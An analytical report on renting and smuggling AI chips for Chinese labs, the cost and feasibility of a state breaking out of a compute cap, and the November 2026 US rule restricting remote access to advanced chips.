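The second limit was less clear. According to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), serving Chinese customers remotely was not necessarily illegal, but it could become so if a cloud company acted on a Chinese company's behalf. A provider was fairly safe if it bought chips for its general business and later found a Chinese customer, but it was closer to being a purchasing agent if it bought them to a Chinese customer's order with that customer's money. Large leases tend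 toward the second arrangement because a young cloud company can rarely borrow billions of dollars without a committed customer.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 introduced a license requirement for certain overseas data centers that supply a lot of compute to Chinese companies.

### Kimi K3 and the chips in Thailand

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came close to the leading American systems, although Moonshot had much less compute than their developers. On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot on X of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, in this case those of Anthropic's Fable. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips, which belong to the Blackwell Ultra generation, and had used other GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (quoted in Quartz, 2026).

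Kratsios did not say outright that Moonshot trained K3 in Thailand. He said "likely", and the passage about Thailand refers to Moonshot's models in general. The statement also combines two acts that differ legally. Acquiring the servers would have broken the ban on selling Blackwells to Chinese companies, but using a foreign company's chips in Thailand could have been an ordinary lease, which was mostly lawful in July.

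Other reports support parts of his account. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot used a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud, which its sources identified as H200s, an older model than Blackwells. Alibaba disputed the type of chip but not the deal, according to The Next Web. The Information and Bloomberg could both be right, since a lab can use different clusters for experiments, the main training run and later stages of training.

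The evidence about location is weaker, and some of it points to China. Tom's Hardware reported that Moonshot had evaded American export controls and also Chinese import controls, which would matter only if hardware had entered China. In November Bloomberg described documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 chips, far fewer than the 20,000 in the reported Alibaba cluster.

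Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment on Kratsios's post. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the accusation. There is good public evidence that Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia chips and fair evidence that some of them were Blackwells, but the claim about Thailand comes from Kratsios. Inspecting the model's weights would not test that claim, because they don't record which country the chips were in.

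### Megaspeed and the difference between a lease and smuggling

Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose records the first section described, ran chips for Alibaba in Malaysia. US officials also suspect it of passing chips to China. It began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company whose owners include the central government and several local governments. 7Road split it off in 2023. If Megaspeed had remained a Chinese subsidiary, its purchases of restricted chips would have been illegal. The New York Times reported that Nvidia examined Megaspeed's ownership and concluded that its parent was outside China and had no Chinese shareholders.

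According to people who spoke to the same newspaper, Alibaba promised to be a customer of Megaspeed, which used the promise to raise money, bought Nvidia chips and placed them in other companies' data centers. Alibaba and its own customers then used the chips remotely (Stanciuc, 2026, *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*). Five people said that Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix ran chips for Alibaba at a site in Johor, Malaysia, built by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL.

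Megaspeed's internal records list a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Alibaba's Singapore unit, Apex, for 615 computing systems, and a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems. Both come to about $3.45 million per system. If the systems were similar, the deposit was close to the full price of the hardware, and Alibaba was paying for machines that Megaspeed would own. That would bring the arrangement close to the legal limit, itself unclear, on buying hardware for a Chinese company. But AsiaOne reported that the records do not identify who used the computing power and contain no evidence of hardware reaching China.

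The suspicion of smuggling rests on other evidence. In September 2024 a US export-control official visited Megaspeed's data center in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. This worried US officials because some smugglers show inspectors the chips and then ship them elsewhere. Tom's Hardware reported that the officials also noticed that the number of chips Megaspeed imported did not match the capacity of the data centers it had disclosed. Two of the people who described the Alibaba arrangement said chips meant for such data centers sometimes went to China. As of October 2025, however, US officials had no conclusive evidence that Megaspeed had diverted any.

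Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). But four months later, Nvidia told The New York Times that its staff had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed was running a small commercial cloud. Nvidia confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months but did not explain why. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and there are no reports of criminal charges against it.

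On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to the Entity List. They now need a license for any item under US export controls, with a presumption of denial. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips, but did not claim to have proved a diversion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips. The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) notes that the listing followed public complaints from Treasury Secretary Bessent that Commerce had not yet acted. The listing shows that officials suspect diversion, and the criminal case may eventually show whether they are right.

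A separate case in Thailand is closer to plain smuggling, because the customers allegedly received the physical servers. US prosecutors allege that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro worked with a Southeast Asian company and a series of brokers to divert AI servers. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reports that people familiar with the matter identified the company as a Bangkok firm and Alibaba as one of several final customers in China.

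| | Lease | Smuggling |
|---|---|---|
| What enters China | Model weights and results | Chips |
| Who has physical control | An operator abroad | A buyer in China |
| US law before November 2026 | Mostly lawful | Illegal |
| What a later cutoff does | Ends the customer's access | Leaves delivered chips working |
| What inspectors find at the declared site | Chips at work | Missing chips, or chips that later disappear |

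A company can do both, and the purchase orders, import records and data center contracts may look the same either way. Inspectors can tell the two apart only by checking that particular chips are at the declared site, then checking again later. Even then, inspectors would not know who was using the chips.

### What a breakout could take home

If China broke out of a compute cap, it would already control any smuggled chips, but it could use leased chips only while the operator kept the connection open. If Aolani had installed all 36,000 B200s and Beijing told ByteDance to use them for a forbidden model, ByteDance would have a single pool of modern chips. Their combined peak speed would be 4.5 times that of the 20,000 H200s on which Moonshot reportedly trained K3.

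ByteDance could protect a training run by regularly copying its checkpoints to China. A checkpoint, the saved state from which a run can resume, is larger than the finished weights because it includes extra numbers that the training program needs. Common methods use 10 to 16 bytes per weight, so a checkpoint for a model of K3's size would be 28 to 45 terabytes. Copying it over a line of 10 gigabits per second would take six to ten hours. With one copy a day, ByteDance would lose a day or two of training in a sudden lockout.

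Replacing the chips would be harder. Matching the lost cluster's peak speed would take about 600,000 H20s. China has much more than 90,000 H100e at home, about 1.8 million by ChinaTalk's count, but the chips are of many types and belong to many companies. ByteDance would have to gather enough of them in one place, take them away from other work and adapt its training program to them, since a program for Nvidia chips does not run on Huawei's without changes.

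A rented cluster would also make secrecy difficult. Aolani's staff could observe the power use and network traffic, and would have physical access to machines with the half-trained model in memory. The building's owner could also evict the cluster's operator. Bridge Data Centres, part of the American investment firm Bain Capital, removed Megaspeed as a tenant after the smuggling allegations, according to Tom's Hardware.

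Once the finished weights are in China, though, closing the foreign site cannot undo the training. The Chinese company could serve the model from home and keep improving it there. Some improvements take little time. LMSYS raised K3's score on a mathematics test from 43% to 77% in a 12-hour run by training a small set of additional weights. A single test is weak evidence of general ability, but this result shows that a model can be usefully improved after the main run.

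A larger successor would again need a large cluster. Moonshot is discussing Kimi K4, which would be significantly bigger than K3, and needs more advanced Nvidia chips to train it, The Information reported. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that the company had agreed to pay $150 million for access to Blackwells in Indonesia but dropped the deal in the week Washington announced the remote-access rule. At the price per chip in Tencent's Japanese lease, that sum would have paid for only about 1,900 B200s.

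## Renting enough compute for one frontier training run

To break out of a compute cap on rented hardware, a state would need about 20 times as many chips as Moonshot's abandoned lease would have covered, or roughly 40,000 chips of the same generation (100,000 H100e). That is slightly more than ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia (about 90,000 H100e) and less than 1% of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. Any large technology company could afford this, but it is much harder to find that many connected chips that aren't already rented.

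### Days and dollars

Take a model that needs 5 × 10^26 operations, which is about what Epoch AI's model database gives for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. Assume that each H100e has a peak of 10^15 operations per second and that the chips achieve 35% of it. The breakout formula then gives

**5 × 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35) ≈ 14.3 million seconds**

or 165 days. With 500,000 H100e the run would take 33 days. The peak of 10^15 is roughly the H100's speed in 16 bits, so a developer that managed to train entirely in 8 bits at the same 35% would need only half the time.

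Developers rarely publish the size of their runs, so the largest run of 2026 could be well above or below this figure. Compute for leading runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, which has little data on closed models since early 2025. Another fourfold step from Grok 4 would be 2 × 10^27 operations. But Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each used less than 10^26 operations and often far less. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported his remarks in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the 10^26 figure includes the later stages of training. A reply to the post notes that Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

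| H100e on the run | 10^26 operations | 5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 (ByteDance's planned cluster) | 37 days | 184 days | 735 days |
| 100,000 | 33 days | 165 days | 661 days |
| 300,000 | 11 days | 55 days | 220 days |
| 500,000 | 7 days | 33 days | 132 days |

The first column is the worrying one for anyone designing a cap. It assumes methods as efficient as Anthropic's, which a rival may not have, but methods spread. backslashN fears that clusters too small for inspectors to watch could soon train dangerous models. Scientists at the labs have proposed limits that don't depend on chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses an OpenAI proposal to tie limits to pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model compresses text. Such a limit would apply wherever a developer trained the model,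 but someone would still have to discover that the model existed.

The cost estimate depends on which price index is used. A B300, from Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra generation, has about the same 8-bit speed as a B200, so each chip counts as 2.5 H100e in the table below.

| Chip and price measure, 2026 | Per chip-hour | Per H100e-hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100, actual transactions, mid-October | $2.74 | $2.74 |
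| H100, median advertised rate, mid-October | $3.53 | $3.53 |
| B300, Liquid Compute index, November 24 | $7.19 | $2.88 |
| B200, implied price, November 28 | $9.52 | $3.81 |
| B300, implied price, November 28 | $10.85 | $4.34 |

The H100 prices are from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the implied prices are from its *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The Business Times published the index from Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for computing capacity, in *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). The two B300 prices are four days apart and differ by half.

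A run of 5 × 10^26 operations takes about 397 million H100e-hours, so it would cost between $1.1 billion and $1.7 billion. Tencent's lease in Japan cost $1.2 billion, which is within that range. A run of 10^26 would cost $220 million to $340 million, and one of 2 × 10^27 would cost $4.3 billion to $6.9 billion.

At the same daily price per chip, renting 500,000 chips for 33 days would cost as much as renting 100,000 for 165 days, but few operators would free up 500,000 chips for a customer who planned to leave after a month. If the shortest lease were one year, the smaller cluster would cost $2.4 billion to $3.8 billion and the larger one $12 billion to $19 billion. The state would pay five times as much to finish four months sooner, and would keep the larger cluster for another eleven months unless someone cut off its access.

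These sums also leave out the experiments that come before a large run. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. A state could do much of that work at home under its cap, since small experiments look the same whether or not they lead to a legal model.

### How much capacity is free

Nobody publishes a vacancy rate for AI chips, so the upper bound of 9 million H100e on Chinese rentals is weak evidence of how much a new customer could rent next month.

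Rental prices indicate that the market was tight for most of 2026. Liquid Compute's hourly price for a B300 rose 70%, from $4.55 in November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026. In May, Epoch AI estimated the year's rise in rental prices at about 30% and named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes. Long leases, including those of Chinese customers in Southeast Asia, also keep chips off the market.

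Buyers of new hardware now wait 26 to 40 weeks for B300s and 14 to 26 weeks for GB300 systems, according to supply-chain sources cited in Stan's *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (2026). Installation after delivery took the cloud company CoreWeave about three months in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year.

The quickest way to get a large block of chips is to take over a site that is already running. Anthropic did this in 2026 when it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. It will pay up to $15 billion a year, which Epoch AI suspects includes a large premium. The deal shows that one customer can rent three times the compute in the scenario from a single provider, but it depended on xAI being willing to give up chips it had intended for its own models.

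The American rule of November 2026 pushed Chinese customers out of part of the market. Ronit Jain, Liquid Compute's chief executive, said Asian cloud companies that had been selling to Tencent and other Chinese firms were left with excess capacity, which they were trying to sell to American buyers. Jain's company makes money from such trades, but other reports support his account. Stan's *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (2026) mentions thousands of B300s up for resale, many originally meant for data centers with Chinese customers.

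The surplus looks modest so far. Ten thousand B300s would be 25,000 H100e, a quarter of what the scenario requires. The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or operators have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If that sum is the full value of five-year leases at $7.19 an hour, it corresponds to about 40,000 B300s, almost exactly the scenario's 100,000 H100e. But some of those chips may never have left the factory. Other customers also seem to be absorbing what the Chinese ones gave up, since the B300's price had fallen by only 7% by late November, and prices for the H100, H200 and B200 rose in the last week of the month.

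For now, the surplus favors an American breakout over a Chinese one. The sellers are looking for customers in the United States and Western Europe, so they would welcome an American lab that suddenly wanted another 100,000 H100e in Malaysia.

### One large site or many small ones

Few sites are large enough for the whole run. Besides Colossus 1, the largest known sites include Amazon's campus in Indiana, where Anthropic had about 500,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and Colossus 2, which xAI plans to expand to 1.4 million. All of them are in the United States. Even ByteDance's planned cluster would have fewer than 100,000 H100e, so a Chinese developer that wanted 500,000 abroad would probably have to combine several sites.

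Ordinary training is impractical across distant sites connected by rented lines, because the chips have to combine their results after every step, perhaps every ten seconds. For a model with 2.8 trillion weights, the size of Kimi K3, each exchange would be about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight and would take 75 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second line. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers in 2023, but it used its own network, which is far faster than what a tenant would normally find between two rented buildings.

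Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested a way to exchange results much less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps. The sites then average their changes, apply the average to a shared copy and resume from it. *DiLoCo* (Douillard et al., 2023) found that eight groups of chips could match ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. At ten seconds a step, 500 steps take 83 minutes, so the 75-minute exchange would just fit if the chips kept computing during it. But the study's largest model had 400 million weights, one seven-thousandth as many as K3. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles et al., 2025) tested models with up to 10 billion weights and found that the method compared better with ordinary training as models grew.

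Jaghouar and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, used a version of the method to train a model of 10 billion weights on up to 14 servers across three continents. The chips were computing 83% to 96% of the time and achieved 36% to 41% of their peak speed, so the scenario's 35% isn't wildly optimistic even for scattered chips. If waiting reduced the breakout run's speed by 17%, the run would take 199 days instead of 165.

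That is a tolerable delay, but the evidence for it is thin. Training INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10^22 operations, roughly 8,000 times fewer than the scenario's run, and used 14 servers, while 40,000 B300s would fill 5,000. Failures become more frequent as machines are added, and averaging less often may increase the number of operations a very large model needs to reach the same quality. A government could reasonably plan on two or three big sites, but training across fifty small ones would require research.

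Scattered chips are better suited to reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. Most of the chips in this stage only generate attempts, which requires little more than a recent copy of the weights. As labs do more of their training this way, small rented sites become more useful.

### From contract to finished model

Renting one chip takes almost no time. The American provider Massed Compute's page *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand* advertises setup in about 90 seconds for hourly rentals and one to three days for whole servers. A lease of 5,000 servers takes much longer and requires negotiations over power, prepayment, insurance and the lender's consent.

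Moving the data is a small part of the delay. A text collection of 30 trillion tokens (word fragments) is about 120 terabytes and would take 27 hours to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second line.

Suppose the state finds an empty, working cluster of 100,000 H100e, signs the lease in a month, and spends a week copying data and doing test runs. These times are guesses, and they are short for a contract worth over a billion dollars. On these assumptions, the main run would end about 200 days after the decision to break out. With 500,000 H100e, it would end after 70 days, more than half of them spent on preparation.

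If the chips have to be ordered, delivery takes 98 to 280 days and installation takes two weeks to three months. With a 165-day training run, the total is 9 to 18 months, not counting negotiations. A state that starts looking for chips only after deciding to break out has probably started too late, so the dangerous leases are those that companies have already signed for ordinary commercial reasons.

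### The rush of November 2026

Chinese AI companies recently expected Washington to restrict remote access to chips, and some began looking for compute to rent before it could.

AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity as spy scandal* (2026), a Reuters story of November 12, relies on three unnamed sources. They said that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to lock in overseas chips, that some companies had contacted data center operators, and that smaller labs were considering the same. None of them described a signed lease, so "rush" may overstate what happened, at least in the first four days.

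The companies already faced two obstacles. Nvidia had told its cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). The Commerce Department was also further along with its remote access rule than the companies may have realized. It was already finalizing the rule when Reuters described their inquiries, according to two people cited in The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*.

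The department released the rule on November 16 (Haslam, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*, 2026), and it took effect three days later. The rule's threshold is so low that it covers almost any AI data center, according to the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026). Companies hoping to sign a deal after the scandal broke had eight days before the rule was released and eleven before it took effect. Moonshot's Indonesian deal ended in the same week.

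Suppliers then also began restricting sales. Two people told CNBC that sellers of Nvidia chips had told cloud companies they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese customers, according to Stan's November 26 summary of the report. Nvidia asked partners to suspend server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to an industry insider in Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers in those countries that they cannot ship servers already on order, according to Nanos, Patel and Sherman's *No Red Flags* (2026).

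The price data show no sign of a surge either. The B300 was cheaper on November 24 than at the end of October, but with only those two readings, a spike of a few days could have gone unnoticed.

The episode is an imperfect guide to a breakout. The companies were commercial buyers acting on a rumor, with no government funding or directing them. A state in a hurry could outbid everyone and pay in advance, but it would also alarm its rival much more. The companies in November were trying to protect an ordinary business, yet they lost much of the market within three weeks.

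Existing leases were disrupted less than new ones. Data centers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or cut off their Chinese customers, AIAIAI.FYI reports. In that time, 100,000 H100 equivalents could perform about 2.7 × 10^26 operations, more than it took to train most of this year's Claude models.

The rush also reached the grey market, where traders began to stockpile chips. By late November a B300 server in Shenzhen cost up to $3.4 million, Stan reported. With the usual eight chips per server, that is up to $425,000 a chip, or almost seven years' rent at Liquid Compute's price. Buyers evidently pay a great deal for chips that nobody abroad can switch off. Equipping the scenario's cluster at that price would cost $17 billion.

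### Secret use by either state

A state could also try to break out secretly. China would probably do this through a lab that uses chips held under someone else's name. ByteDance's lease in Norway, made through a Singapore subsidiary, is an innocent example of this arrangement. An American firm could use its own foreign campus while inspectors watched its sites at home.

Chinese companies have foreign campuses too. Thailand approved a $24.8 billion TikTok data project this year, according to Yicai Global. But under the ownership rules, such sites can't lawfully hold the best Nvidia chips.

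The Chinese lab would have more outsiders to worry about. The operator, the building's landlord, the chip seller and the bank each see part of the arrangement, and any of them might ask who the customer is. Banks are now pressing data center clients for details of who uses their chips, according to The Business Times, and lenders recently delayed a loan extension for a company with a data center in Malaysia and many Chinese clients. Banks have a lot to check, because between 32% and 63% of Southeast Asia's data center capacity has links to China, according to Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026). The width of that range suggests that the links are often hard to establish.

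An American company training on its own campus has no outside operator, pays no chip rental and needs no new lease. It would only have to move other work off the chips. Because no one would be renting them, customer checks would not detect the run. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using about 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025, and a 100,000-chip run would occupy 8% of a fleet that size.

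Power use provides some information in both cases. At the density of OpenAI's Texas campus, 100,000 H100e need about 116 megawatts, which no grid operator could overlook. Chips in a large training run also draw power more steadily than chips that answer users, because user demand rises and falls with waking hours. But power readings can't show whether a model is forbidden or permitted, and on a campus of several hundred megawatts the run could be a small part of the total.

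Billing records are more precise where they exist. They show how many chips a customer had, of what type and for how long, which is enough to calculate a ceiling on the operations in a run. An inspector who found 397 million H100e-hours charged to one customer would know that a run of 5 × 10^26 operations was possible, without reading any of the customer's data. For an American firm's own campus, the nearest equivalent is the internal log that assigns chips to teams, and inspectors would have to trust the company not to alter it.

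The remaining source of evidence is the people involved. A frontier run occupies many engineers for months, and some of them may object to the work. Much of the public knowledge of Chinese rentals comes from insiders and internal records rather than inspections. But such evidence tends to come late. The Megaspeed records that reporters reviewed in 2026 cover deals from 2024 and 2025. A run on 500,000 H100e would finish in 33 days, so a treaty that relied on whistleblowers would need to reward them for speaking early and protect them both in the host state and at home.

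### Proposals for identifying customers

Banks have to verify their customers' identities, and several proposals would extend that duty to cloud companies. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) suggested that providers verify and report only customers who rent enough compute for a frontier model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) added that providers could check a customer's claims against billing and technical data they already collect, without looking inside the customer's programs.

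The Commerce Department proposed a narrower version in January 2024. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and their ultimate owners, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious hacking. The proposal would have covered a Chinese lab renting Oracle's chips, but not ByteDance's lease with Aolani, because Aolani is neither an American company nor a reseller of an American cloud.

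President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, set provisional reporting thresholds of 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. The scenario's 100,000 H100e would be exactly at the cluster threshold. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have fallen below the model threshold, so a scheme based on it would now miss models near the frontier.

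The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clear authority over remote use of restricted chips. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not acted on it by mid-November. Like Nvidia's quota and the sellers' new conditions, the bill serves American export control and was not designed to help China check on the United States.

A cap between the two countries would require identifying large compute customers from both. Cloud companies in third countries could report every large customer to a joint body. They would also have to report compute that companies use on their own campuses, because most of the American offshore total is there.

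## The November 2026 US rule on remote access, and cutting off a rival

The rule that disrupted the rental market in November 2026 formally governs chip shipments. It requires a license to ship chips to a data center that supplies a lot of compute to Chinese companies, and existing suppliers risk losing access to future chips. Over several years, the rule could greatly reduce how much compute Chinese labs can rent, but it would be a slow way to stop a training run that had already begun.

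### What the rule requires

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following an executive order. Its main provision applies to anyone who exports an advanced AI chip, ships it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. They need a license if they know the chip will go into a data center that gives a "significant volume" of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will decide applications case by case.

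The test depends on where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, so ByteDance can't avoid it by signing through a Singapore subsidiary. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller gains little by not asking who its customers are.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The count covers a single data center or several "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't stay under the limit by spreading one Chinese customer's computing across five linked sites. The rule also removes the usual allowance for small amounts of American content, so a single covered chip brings a foreign-made server under US law.

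If a data center starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after its chips have arrived, the owner or operator must then get a license, even if it had no part in the original sale. Data centers that were already doing so before November 19 have 90 days to get one, or they "face future export restrictions", which is a weaker threat than an order to disconnect. It would matter to a cloud company that planned to keep buying Nvidia chips, but less to one that already had all the chips it wanted.

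The rule covers data centers "wherever located", but apparently not those in the United States. No one exports or reexports a chip that Oracle installs in Texas, so a Chinese company that rents it seems to fall outside the rule. The gap may be deliberate, because Washington has the most control over chips on its own soil.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on a social network or products in an online shop, because BIS considers them a lesser threat. But these systems can run on the same accelerators that train language models, and ByteDance, one of the largest Chinese renters, owns one of the world's best-known recommender systems. If ByteDance moved exempt chips to training, the operator would need a license for the new use, but this requirement could be enforced only if someone noticed the change.

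A separate provision requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whether or not a Chinese company will use them, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). So Microsoft can equip a site in Johor without this license, but a Malaysian competitor there needs one. The exemption does not extend to the main provision, so a supplier would still need a license if it knew that Microsoft would rent the chips to a large Chinese customer. Over time, the two provisions together should leave American companies with more of Southeast Asia's new compute.

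### How low the threshold is

An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. A total TPP of 12 million is therefore equal to about 760 H100s, or about 300 B200s at 2.5 H100e per chip. A cluster of that size would need less than a megawatt at the density of OpenAI's Texas campus.

| Cluster | H100e | Multiple of the threshold |
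|---|---|---|
| 32 servers with B300s, as in the disputed Moonshot documents | 640 | 0.8 |
| ByteDance's chips in Norway (at least 2,000 B200s) | 5,000 | 7 |
| Tencent's lease in Japan (15,000 B200s) | 37,500 | 49 |
| ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia (36,000 B200s) | 90,000 | 120 |

The Moonshot servers were reportedly in China and appear here only for scale.

A lab that stayed just under the threshold would need about 12 years for a run of 10^26 operations, with its chips running at 35% of peak speed. To assemble 100,000 H100e in amounts below the threshold, it would have to rent from at least 132 data centers that were not linked to one another. If the lab then connected them itself to train one model, BIS could argue that they had become linked. That argument could be harder to make for reinforcement learning, where the connections can be looser because most chips only generate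 attempts.

The preamble refers in one place to compute for "an entity" and in another to compute for "companies", so it is unclear whether BIS would add together the compute that a data center provides to, say, ten small Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and how compute is added up. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

### Whether export law reaches a service

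For more than 17 years, BIS held that selling computing power was not an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which concluded that export rules did not cover computing capacity supplied through a grid or cloud. BIS reaffirmed the position in 2014. Wiley reads the new rule as keeping the old position but narrowing it considerably.

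The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed it by regulating the chip and treating the cloud service as a use of the chip. Export law has long allowed the government to restrict a product because of what the buyer will do with it, and BIS calls the new control "a logical extension" of its existing license requirement for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China. BIS had already used hardware licenses in a similar way. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chip sales to China with case-by-case review. One condition listed in the Federal Register was that the recipient would screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.

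This reasoning is strongest for chips that have not yet shipped, because the government asks what they are for when the exporter seeks permission to send them abroad. It is weaker when an operator gives a new customer remote access to a chip that has been in Malaysia since 2025, because the chip has not moved or changed owners. BIS can reply that its regulations define a transfer within a country to include a change in end use. An operator could answer that the chip has always been used to rent out compute, and that the industry learned from the 2009 opinion that this was lawful.

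According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies. This matters to operators because an application to continue a lease must describe the lease, which would give BIS evidence against the applicant if it thought the original arrangement was illegal.

Courts may not settle any of this soon. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 without first inviting comments. The same act exempts export controls from most of the judicial review that regulations ordinarily face. A challenger would mainly have to argue that BIS had exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution, and companies that depend on BIS for licenses seldom sue it.

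Congress could remove the doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the 2018 law to let the Commerce Department control access to an item over a network much as it controls shipment. The act would probably also let the department regulate Chinese customers of data centers inside the United States. The House passed it by a large majority in January 2026, but the Senate had not acted by mid-November. For now, critics of the rule can cite the bill and ask why Congress would need to grant a power that BIS already had. Supporters can answer that a law may simply confirm an existing power.

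### The first weeks

Nvidia had begun to restrict its partners before the rule appeared. It told cloud partners to cap their Chinese business at 49%, according to a Financial Times report relayed on November 3 by Stan (2026) in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*. Nvidia gave the instruction orally, through sales and regional teams, according to a summary of the same report by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026) adds that the limit applies to new contracts and that it is unclear whether it is binding.

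Nvidia's quota would have done little to guard against a breakout, because a limit on the Chinese share does not limit the amount of compute Chinese customers can rent. A partner with 205,000 H100e could rent 100,000 of them to a Chinese lab and still comply, and a partner over the limit could meet it by finding more customers elsewhere.

Chip sellers then set a stricter condition than either Nvidia or the rule. The condition, which Stan relayed from CNBC on November 26, bars any rental to Chinese firms, although the rule's main provision requires no license below 12 million TPP. Sellers probably find a total ban easier to police, because they can ask whether a cloud company has Chinese customers but can't easily check how many chips each customer uses every month.

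A single unnamed insider told Yicai Global that Nvidia had temporarily paused shipments to Southeast Asia. Lenders reportedly delayed a Malaysian data center company's loan extension, citing due diligence. Both reports are thinly sourced, but they fit with the offers of spare capacity to American customers. Stan reported that the Malaysian government told 117 approved data center projects to comply with the rule.

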